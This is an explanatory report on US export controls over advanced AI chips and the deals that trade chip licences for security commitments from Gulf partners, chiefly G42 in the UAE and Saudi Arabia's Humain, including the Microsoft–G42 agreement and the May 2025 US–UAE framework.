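# Bilateral deals that trade advanced AI chips for security commitments: the Gulf and other partner states

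## What is traded, and why can the United States set the terms?

Since 2023 the United States has used its control over the export of advanced AI chips to win commitments from partner states, most of them in the Persian Gulf. These chips are processors, such as Nvidia's GB300, that are powerful enough to fall under American export controls. A state needs American permission to buy them in quantity, and in return American officials have asked for promises about Chinese equipment, export controls, data-centre security and investment. The best-known partners, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, each work mainly through a state-backed company: G42 in Abu Dhabi, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and Humain, which belongs to the Saudi kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

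Nvidia and its competitors own the chips and sell them at commercial prices. The US government provides the export licence, which permits a particular shipment or set of shipments, often with conditions attached. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, grants or refuses the licence. A partner state therefore pays the seller for the chips and makes policy commitments to the US government in exchange for the licence.

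### The chips and the alternatives

AI developers want these processors because they do enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. Training a large model takes thousands of them running together, and serving the finished model to users takes more. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which are now several generations old. The Gulf plans are larger. Chavez's *U.S. AI Statecraft* (2025) reports that the first phase of G42's campus in Abu Dhabi should hold around 100,000 GB300s, and that Humain wants to process 7 percent of the world's AI workloads by 2030. The Gulf states can supply the land, capital and buildings for these projects, but not the chips.

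Most of the chips bound for Gulf data centres never enter the United States. Nvidia designs them in California and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. They can still fall under American export regulations through the foreign direct product rule, which covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a factory that depends on American equipment. Chip designers use American software and the most advanced factories use American machines, so a shipment from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi can need the same licence as one from Texas. This reach has political limits. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warns that Japan and the Netherlands, whose help Washington needs to keep chip-making equipment out of China, could be slow to cooperate if the United States pressed its allies too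 hard.

When the Gulf deals took shape, buyers had no equally good supplier to turn to if they rejected US terms. CSIS judged in early 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, was at least one to two generations behind, both in the performance of its processors and in its capacity to manufacture them. Manufacturing capacity matters as much as performance to a state that wants tens of thousands of chips on a schedule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) then made the Chinese option even less attractive by announcing guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific models in Huawei's Ascend line.

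That picture is now almost two years old. In October 2025, Chavez warned that China was advancing rapidly in AI chips and expanding its cloud business abroad, and that America's window in the Gulf might be narrowing. Still, in November 2026 US officials were closing a route by which Chinese companies use American chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the new rule to concern about foreign adversaries running their workloads on chips in third countries, including through rented cloud capacity. Chinese firms have the easiest access to Huawei's products and the strongest political reasons to buy them. If they still go abroad to rent American chips, those chips are probably better, or at least easier to get in quantity. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how large the gap is.

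### How the licence works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the President to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, explains in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce keeps a list of controlled items. Commerce may require a licence to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a country.

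Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts destination countries into groups, and a country can be in more than one. Country Group A:5 gets the most favourable treatment. The D groups cover countries that raise specific concerns, with D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, and D:4 for missile technology. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

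Until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, American firms could sell a range of products and services in China across the semiconductor supply chain. BIS imposed its first controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. Its stated reason was that the chips, and the AI models trained on them, can help in designing weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

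A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to the Gulf through *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send the chips to any country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless that country was also in one of two favoured groups, A:5 or A:6. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule for these chips to the same countries. The UAE was covered because it was in D:4, a list about missiles. The controls also covered Saudi Arabia and a number of other states in the Gulf and Central Asia. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the extension partly to fear of diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a country or user not authorised to have them, in this case China.

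The 2023 rule generally favoured approving exports to the Gulf but did not guarantee licences. BIS reviewed applications for China and the other arms-embargoed countries with a presumption of denial. For the remaining countries it adopted a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Microsoft and its Emirati partners grew frustrated as they waited for licences while the Biden administration spent months helping to broker the G42 deal and failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE. American leverage over a friendly state came from this delay and from the conditions BIS could attach to a licence.

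Licence conditions can cover who runs the chips, who uses them and what they are used for. When the US government approved chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in September 2024, it restricted access and use, with some restrictions specific to China. For later shipments to the Gulf, Chavez expected a ban on Chinese technology and personnel, logs that auditors can examine, and US inspection rights. Other conditions protect American customers. Under a January 2026 rule on certain chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026), an applicant must certify that the export will not delay orders from buyers in the United States.

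Licence conditions were particularly important for remote access, the use of chips over a network. A condition in the licence of a data centre abroad could stop it from renting its chips to a Chinese company. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export. On Wiley Rein's reading, the general rules therefore did not prevent such rentals until November 2026.

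### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to bring advanced chip exports to all countries under one rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and chip-making economies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could import advanced chips almost without restriction. Countries under arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Everyone else, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fell into a middle tier, which CSIS noted grouped India, Israel and Switzerland with Yemen.

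BIS gave each middle-tier country a quota set in total processing performance, a measure of computing capacity. The quota was equivalent to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips for the whole period to the end of 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s needed only a notification and did not count towards it. Newer, more powerful chips used up the quota faster, so it covered only about 13,200 GB300s, according to CSIS. The quota's total computing power was fixed, but it was a shrinking share of what the leading American companies would have by 2027.

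A country or company could get past the quota, at a price:

- A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States.
- An American or allied company could apply once for trusted status and then build across the middle tier. American companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and three-quarters in the top tier, with no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country.
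- A middle-tier company such as G42 could apply for a national version of that status. It allowed about 100,000 H100s, or their equivalent in newer chips, by the end of 2025 and about 320,000 by the end of 2027.

Trusted status came with security requirements. CSIS counts 19 for the allied companies, from reporting chip installations and vetting staff to following rules for disposing of old hardware. Companies also had to check their customers and notify the US authorities before training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about ten times the scale of GPT-4-generation models. Middle-tier applicants faced closer scrutiny over their Chinese suppliers, and BIS "strongly encouraged" them to obtain an assurance between the two governments first.

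The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without having trained it, so chip controls alone would not have prevented models from being stolen or transferred. Companies could not store the weights of the most powerful closed models in arms-embargoed countries, and could export them only to organisations headquartered in the top tier, under strict cybersecurity standards. Models with openly published weights were exempt. CSIS argued that this exemption gave middle-tier states a perverse incentive to favour open models, a field in which Chinese developers are strong.

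CSIS also had a broader objection, that middle-tier states would resent a policy meant to keep them a generation behind and might band together to build a modest AI industry of their own. For the Gulf, though, the rule was in one respect a relaxation. Any purchase there had needed a licence since 2023, and the rule introduced an exemption for small orders, a quota and a route to trusted status. CSIS thought the UAE was well placed to use that route. The Carnegie Endowment complained that the rule offered no path from the middle tier to the top one. Still, a middle-tier government could know in advance how many chips it might get and roughly what it would have to do to get them.

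### The rescission and what stayed in force

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying and in the same week as President Trump's visit to the Gulf. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

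The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. GAO concluded a year later, in May 2026, that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce was simply operating as if it were gone. Commerce drafted a replacement that would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

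For those eighteen months BIS enforced roughly the 2023 arrangement. Exporters needed a licence to ship to Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, with the same exception for favoured countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, wherever that company operated (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Exporters were unsure whether the requirement for these companies still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved the older requirement for Chinese-owned companies into its own worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had stopped enforcing (Wise, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed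 that exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still needed a licence.

Gulf buyers therefore needed permission both before the Diffusion Rule and after its rescission. The rescission removed the quota and the public list of requirements, leaving the terms to negotiation, and those terms could be generous. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each (Soliman, 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Each authorisation was more than two and a half times the rule's basic quota for an entire middle-tier country, although under the rule a company with national trusted status could have reached about 84,000 GB300s by the end of 2027.

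The November 2026 rule restored a firm legal basis for the country-based requirements of 2023. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries to which chip exports need a licence, citing the risk of diversion, and exempted qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for these chips. Exporters now also need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide customers from China or other arms-embargoed countries with computing power above a threshold equal to roughly 760 H100s. The UAE moved to Country Group A:5 in July 2026, but its buyers still need a licence for advanced AI chips unless they are approved entities.

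### What a partner promises

The governments and companies have published few of the terms in full. Some of what partners have done was formally voluntary, though they did it with a licence in view. The usual commitments are these:

- Removing Chinese equipment. G42 took Huawei hardware out of its systems.
- Divesting from Chinese firms. G42 sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment wanted Washington to press the Gulf states to cut off investment in China's AI and semiconductor sectors altogether.
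- Screening customers. The data-centre operator checks who is renting its computing power and turns away Chinese entities. G42 and its affiliates also promised to check business partners against the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of restricted parties.
- Aligning export controls. The partner state polices imports, re-exports and goods in transit under rules close to the American ones. In the UAE, BIS keeps an export control officer who works with the local authorities.
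- Investing in the United States. Chavez counts Gulf capital for American AI development among Washington's economic aims, and the Federal Register notice on the UAE cites Emirati investment of more than $1 trillion as one ground for better treatment.

The first four are security commitments, which are promises to keep technology from rivals, thieves or unauthorised users. They differ from AI safety obligations, which concern dangerous capabilities or behaviour in the models, whoever owns them.

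### The main deals, 2024–2026

| Date | Parties | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Microsoft, G42 | Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in G42; a binding agreement between the companies covers security and compliance | Chavez |
| September 2024 | US government, Microsoft, G42 | US approval of advanced AI chips for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE | Chavez |
| May 2025 | United States, UAE | US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership; plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi | Chavez |
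| May 2025 | Nvidia, Humain | Plan for Humain data centres in Saudi Arabia, with 18,000 GB300s in the first phase | Chavez |
| May 2025 | Amazon Web Services, Humain | Joint investment of more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia | Chavez |
| 19 November 2025 | US government, G42, Humain | US authorisation for each company to buy up to 35,000 GB300s | Soliman |
| 10 July 2026 | United States, UAE | UAE joins Country Group A:5; approved entities can receive advanced AI chips without a licence | Federal Register |

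## What did G42 promise in return for Microsoft's investment in 2024?

G42 promised to give up its Chinese suppliers and shareholdings, to move its business onto Microsoft's cloud, and to keep Chinese firms from training AI models on Microsoft's technology. It first reached an understanding with BIS in 2023 that it would withdraw from China. In April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, the two companies signed a binding contract on security and compliance, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement (IGAA). The parties have not published the terms of the understanding or the text of the contract, so public information about them comes from company statements, letters from members of Congress, and press reports that rely heavily on unnamed officials.

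### Why G42 worried American officials

G42 started in 2018 and grew quickly into a holding company with interests in cloud computing, health care, genome sequencing and an Arabic-language AI model. It did much of this with Chinese partners. Mazzetti and Wong (2023) reported in *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* that Huawei had helped build the infrastructure underneath G42's services. During the pandemic G42 distributed Covid-19 tests from the Chinese firm BGI Genomics and ran vaccine trials with the drug maker Sinopharm. In early 2023 it reportedly bought $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok.

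The CIA and other agencies feared that American technology would pass through G42 to Chinese companies or the Chinese government. They also warned that Beijing could use G42's partnerships to obtain the genetic data of millions of Americans and others. The agencies took an interest in G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who was educated in the United States and had given up American for Emirati citizenship. Pegasus, a company Xiao used to run, had agreed with Huawei in 2017 to develop surveillance technology for police forces.

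The strength of the evidence is hard to judge because the intelligence reports are classified. The commercial ties were real, and G42 had announced many of them itself. It is less clear whether they amounted to links with the Chinese state, which G42 "categorically" denied. Mazzetti and Wong noted that intelligence agencies have difficulty telling whether a foreign company that does business in China is also connected to the country's military or security services. In some cases, they added, a partnership with a firm like Huawei was enough to cause alarm in Washington.

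### The 2023 understanding

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, brought up G42 at the White House with Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, his Emirati counterpart and the company's chairman. The CIA director and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, discussed G42 on separate trips to Abu Dhabi that year. American officials told the Emiratis that they would have to choose between the United States and China in sensitive technologies.

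BIS led the detailed talks, which began that summer. Across the table were Xiao, Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati ambassador in Washington and G42's general counsel, according to Bartenstein, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) in *G42 Made Secret Pact with US to Divest from China*. They report that G42 agreed to cut back its presence in China or face "potentially punitive measures". One of their sources said that G42 was assured in return that it would keep its access to the American technology behind AI applications, including Nvidia's chips. The assurance mattered because, from November 2023, G42 needed a BIS licence for any advanced AI chips it wanted to use in the UAE.

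The two sides disagree about how much pressure American officials put on G42. Mazzetti and Wong's sources said the officials had raised the prospect of sanctions, but a G42 spokesman told Bartenstein and colleagues that nobody had threatened sanctions during the talks. Blacklisting G42 would have hurt Washington too, and the State Department was among those who warned that it would be catastrophic for relations with the UAE.

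G42 also maintains that it had business reasons to leave China. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024), the company dates its strategy of aligning with American partners to 2022. One of its executives said that talks with Microsoft about replacing its infrastructure began late that year, some months before the White House meeting. The explanation is plausible, because the best AI chips and many of the best models were American. But Xiao also gave American pressure as a reason, saying in December 2023 that G42 would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its access to US-made chips (Al-Monitor, 2023). "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao said in the same interview, which Fortune (2023) also quoted. American pressure probably hastened a move G42 was already considering.

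G42 had some American help in meeting the demands. In 2023 the CIA sent an experienced officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether Sheikh Tahnoon could be trusted with advanced AI technology. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how Gannon quietly passed hints to Emirati officials about possible problems in G42's links with China so that they could deal with them. Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to outside compliance checks. Some policymakers in Washington thought this was a good way to draw an ally closer, while others thought the United States was handing a technological advantage to a country it did not fully trust.

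Meanwhile, on 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked Raimondo to consider a harsher measure, which was to put G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist of foreign organisations that American exporters cannot freely supply. Gallagher argued that Huawei could get around US controls by using hardware and cloud services through a partner like G42. Had Raimondo agreed, the bargain with BIS would have collapsed. In February Xiao announced that G42 had already sold all its Chinese investments, and Gallagher welcomed the news, according to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024). Raimondo went to the UAE in March to discuss G42's progress. Bloomberg reported that by then another fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon had taken over the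 stakes or was about to.

### What Microsoft and G42 exchanged

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, signed the investment agreement in Abu Dhabi in early April 2024, and the companies announced it mid-month. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake, and Smith joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The companies also said they would support a $1 billion fund for developers.

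Xiao declined to disclose the financial terms or how much G42 would spend on Azure, but Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) pointed out that Microsoft stood to recover much of its money through cloud fees. Microsoft also gained a partner with a presence in Africa and Central Asia. Smith said that in some markets there, no American technology company had real data centres. The companies announced a joint project in Kenya the following month. The deal offered G42 a route to other American partners and a place for its Arabic model, Jais, in Azure's catalogue.

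The US government put no money into the deal but played a large part in it. The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal* called it "largely orchestrated by the Biden administration". Smith said the government had given Microsoft "strong encouragement" to go ahead. That June, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, described the deal as a positive development because Microsoft was taking Huawei's place, Lim (2024) reported in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*. Washington wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, some of it in front of Microsoft officials, according to a CSIS account cited by L'Orient Today.

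### What the IGAA covers

Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement has no governments among its parties. Microsoft describes it as a binding framework "between two private companies". It requires Microsoft and G42 each to give security assurances to its home government. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* mistakenly treats it as an agreement with the American and Emirati governments.

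Microsoft says that under the IGAA both companies meet or exceed US standards in several areas. Its executives gave some details to Reuters in May 2024, in a report carried as Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Taken together, the public statements amount to this:

- **Cybersecurity and physical security.** The hardest problem was protecting model weights, which nobody could yet keep encrypted while a model was running. Smith thought that a technical solution was at least a year away. Microsoft therefore considered a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside a data centre for the chips and weights, with restricted physical access.
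- **Export controls and technology transfer.** G42 must comply with American rules as they change. If BIS tightens its controls, G42's duties under the contract grow with them.
- **Data protection and responsible AI.** The companies have disclosed the least here. They promise to follow laws and good practice, with few specifics on what G42 may do with a capable model.
- **Customer checks.** G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it. US regulators had proposed a similar "know your customer" rule at the time but had not adopted it.

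Microsoft says it consulted both governments while drafting the contract, as well as Republican and Democratic members and staff in the House and Senate, and changed the text in response to their suggestions. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* likewise credits American lawmakers and national security officials with direct input. Neither account identifies any specific clause that someone requested or changed.

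Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot tell what counts as a breach, who decides whether one has occurred, or how large the penalties are. They also cannot tell how long the duties last, or whether they would survive if Microsoft sold its shares. Microsoft's inspection rights are unclear too. The Next Web reports that Microsoft received audit rights over G42's use of the technology, but Microsoft has spoken only of a compliance system based on "industry best practices and auditing standards". It is also not known whether the promise to leave China appears in the IGAA or only in the understanding with BIS. If the IGAA leaves it out, Microsoft might have no legal claim against G42 over a new investment in China.

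### Why the companies signed a contract and the governments did not

A private contract is an unusual way to keep technology from a rival state, and it was most likely used because American law did not yet cover what officials wanted. In the spring of 2024 the United States had licensing rules for chips, but it had no rules restricting the export of AI models and no binding rule requiring customer checks in the cloud. A contract could cover all three without waiting for Congress or a treaty. Smith seemed to regard the contract as a stopgap and expected regulation that would apply "broadly and not just to Microsoft and G42".

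The contract also lets Microsoft impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so Microsoft need not sue in the UAE, where G42's chairman is the president's brother. Microsoft said it could seize G42's assets in many countries if G42 broke the agreement. This is realistic because most states have signed the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce foreign arbitration awards.

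However, the arrangement is flawed as a safeguard for the United States because normally only a party to a contract can enforce it, and here that means Microsoft. Microsoft owns part of G42, sits on its board and sells it cloud services, so a heavy penalty would hurt Microsoft's own investment and offend an important customer. Financial penalties are also a poor remedy for the theft of model weights, because no arbitrator can retrieve every copy.

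Commerce could also refuse licences for later chip shipments, and BIS could still put G42 on the Entity List. These powers gave officials influence over how the deal developed, some of which they exercised informally. Smith told Reuters that the provisions for Raimondo's approval were "informal", adding that with this commerce secretary "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". Such an understanding depends on who holds the office, and Raimondo left it eight months later.

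### What members of Congress objected to

The companies had divided their plan into two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second could include exporting advanced chips and model weights, possibly to other countries such as Turkey and Egypt. It would need Commerce's approval, and Smith said in May 2024 that it had no firm timetable.

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that month that the executive branch had not given Congress a comprehensive briefing, and he doubted that the safeguards would protect American technology from Chinese espionage. Politico's *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024) described wider unease but acknowledged that American pressure had produced results. Biden administration officials said that the UAE, not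 just G42, had signalled that it was willing to replace telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese vendors.

On 10 July, McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the China committee, objected in a letter to Sullivan that the administration was moving quickly towards an "unprecedented transfer" of sensitive technology without consulting Congress and without clear regulations (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They noted that the UAE's president had recently been in Beijing and had reportedly discussed cooperation on AI. They asked to see a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military before any technology, services or research went to G42. They wrote that the second phase would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails" than the first.

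McCaul and Moolenaar also alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some that were working to evade US sanctions and export controls. The letter doesn't name these entities, so outsiders can't check the claim. The complaint about consultation is easier to assess. Microsoft did talk to Congress, and the letter mentions "numerous productive conversations" with the company. But a company can ignore the comments it invites on a draft, and it cannot brief lawmakers on classified intelligence about its partner. McCaul and Moolenaar wanted the executive branch to explain its reasoning and Congress to help write the rules.

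McCaul was also backing a bipartisan bill to give officials clearer authority over exports of AI models. BIS adopted a control on model weights without the bill, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but stopped enforcing the control within months.

### The chips Microsoft was allowed to send

Commerce approved a licence for a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE in September 2024, after a delay over the risk that the technology would reach China. Under the conditions reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Microsoft had to keep the facility off limits to personnel from countries under a US arms embargo, anyone on the Entity List and anyone under Treasury sanctions. For China, the ban covered people physically in the country, the Chinese government, and staff of any organisation headquartered there. The conditions also barred anyone from an embargoed country from having models trained on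 the chips. The reported terms do not mention running finished models, which also takes computing power and can be just as useful to a customer.

These conditions overlap with the IGAA but have a different legal force. Microsoft may have a contractual claim in London if G42 fails to screen a customer, whereas Microsoft itself violates US export law if it breaks a licence condition. On the points that worried Congress most, the US government could therefore act directly against Microsoft but still had only indirect leverage over G42.

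Microsoft disclosed the chip quantities a year later. Under its Biden-era licences, it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, in GB300s, under what Microsoft called "updated and stringent" safeguards. These would bring Microsoft's computing power in the country to nearly four times its previous level.

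Counting in A100s, a chip from 2020, makes the totals look large. By the performance measure in US export rules, an H100 is worth a little over three A100s and a GB300 about twelve. If Microsoft converted its figures this way, the first batch equalled about 6,800 H100s and the second about 5,000 GB300s. Microsoft also expected to have spent more than $4.6 billion on data centres in the UAE by the end of 2025, three times what it paid for its stake in G42.

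G42 waited longer than Microsoft for its own chips. It obtained some licences under Biden, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), but when the Trump administration began approving exports to the UAE in autumn 2025, it started with American companies. G42 had given up its Chinese suppliers two years earlier. It had also physically separated the computing equipment in its data centres from other systems, such as cameras and cooling, and barred Chinese nationals from working there. Microsoft had been close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE when its licences came through, Smith said in Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). G42 was still waiting in early November. Its authorisation came later that month, for about seven times as many GB300s as Microsoft's September licences covered.

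## What did the United States and the UAE agree in May 2025, and what was delivered?

On 15 May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments launched the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership (the May 2025 framework) and presented plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. Their announcements did not include a number of chips. The best-known figure, 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, came from unnamed people describing a draft. G42 received its first authorisation under the framework in November 2025.

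By early December 2026 the United States had authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 chips for G42. The Emirati ambassador had confirmed a first delivery without giving its size. A G42 subsidiary had finished two buildings on the campus but had not yet brought them into service.

### What the two governments published

The main text is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, a joint statement of four short paragraphs. In it, the United States agreed to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", including the launch of a 1-gigawatt data centre as part of the 5-gigawatt campus. The project would meet "robust US security standards", which the statement does not define. The two governments also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out the plan and monitor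 progress. They based the framework on "a set of joint commitments" but did not list them.

A gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of one large nuclear reactor. Developers give the size of data centres in gigawatts because the electricity supply usually limits how many chips a site can run.

According to a press release the same day, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus on ten square miles of land, and American companies would help operate it. These companies could serve customers within 3,200 kilometres of the campus, an area with nearly half the world's population. The UAE promised measures against diversion and agreed to work with the United States on stricter customer checks. The release reserved the computing power for American "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, and for "approved cloud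 service providers". Commerce did not say who would approve the providers. G42 has its own cloud business, so the wording could have allowed it to sell computing power on the campus as well as build the campus.

The White House's account contained the most concrete Emirati promise. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones. The data-centre commitment is looser than the draft Reuters' sources had described, which required G42 itself to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built at home. The published wording allows any Emirati investor to meet the commitment, and a loan to an American developer might count.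 The White House gave no deadline, and because the commitment depends on how much the UAE builds at home, slower construction in Abu Dhabi would also reduce what the UAE has to support in America.

Two weeks later, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced a "Regulated Technology Environment" in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). This set of physical and cybersecurity rules would apply to approved Emirati organisations that acquire controlled American technology, and would include regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments. The ambassador also mentioned Emirati investment in American digital infrastructure, but not the promise to match the size of the Emirati data centres.

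In these texts, the United States promised to facilitate cooperation but did not entitle the UAE to any chips. BIS kept its power to grant, delay or refuse each licence. The UAE's promises were more specific, but most also lacked a date or a standard by which an outsider could judge whether they had been kept.

### Where the 500,000 chips came from

Two days before the announcement, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025) reported that the Trump administration was considering a much more specific deal, under which the UAE could import 500,000 of the most advanced chips on the market each year until 2027. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres in the country. On 15 May, Reuters' sources gave the same quantities and added that the arrangement might run until 2030 (Malay Mail, 2025).

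Both reports said that the terms were still under negotiation. One of Reuters' sources said that opposition inside the US government had grown over the previous day. The negotiators had not settled what counted as an advanced AI chip, and they planned to leave that and the security requirements to a later working group.

Under that definition, a quota of 500,000 of the best current chips would allow more computing power with each new generation from Nvidia, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas had fixed total computing power. Hawkins and colleagues' sources thought that, even at 2025 chip performance, G42's share could reach the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. They put this at about four times what the Diffusion Rule would have let G42 buy.

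After the announcement, some writers treated the draft as settled. Reuters pointed out that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention greater access to chips. Yet within a day, *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) described "a guaranteed import quota of 500,000" top Nvidia chips a year. When the first licences were granted that autumn, Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* stated in its headline that 500,000 chips were on their way to the Gulf. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) is more careful, describing the 100,000 chips a year for G42 as a quantity the company "had sought in earlier discussions".

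Two news organisations reported the same numbers, so a draft containing them probably existed. There is no public evidence that the United States ever accepted them as an obligation. The 500,000 figure is a sign of what the negotiators had in mind, but a shortfall does not prove that Washington broke a promise.

### Slow licences, and none at first for G42

After May 2025, the Trump administration took months to grant its first chip licences for the UAE. Microsoft received its licence in September. In October, Middle East Eye cited a Bloomberg report that the initial licence under the May agreement included no chips for G42. It also cited earlier Wall Street Journal reporting that US officials wanted to cut off G42's direct access to chips.

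Just Security attributes the delay to several parts of the American government. The Commerce Department reportedly waited until it had pressed the UAE to act on its investment pledges. The State Department hinted that it was still worried about sensitive technology, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati ties to China. The article also notes that G42's approval came after Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and the envoy Steve Witkoff. The timing alone does not show that the purchase influenced the approval.

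The U.S. Department of Commerce finally approved chips for G42 on 19 November 2025, together with an equal amount for Humain in Saudi Arabia. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows the companies to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, which is a ceiling. The limit measures computing power, as Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also explained, so a company that chose a weaker model could buy more than 35,000 chips.

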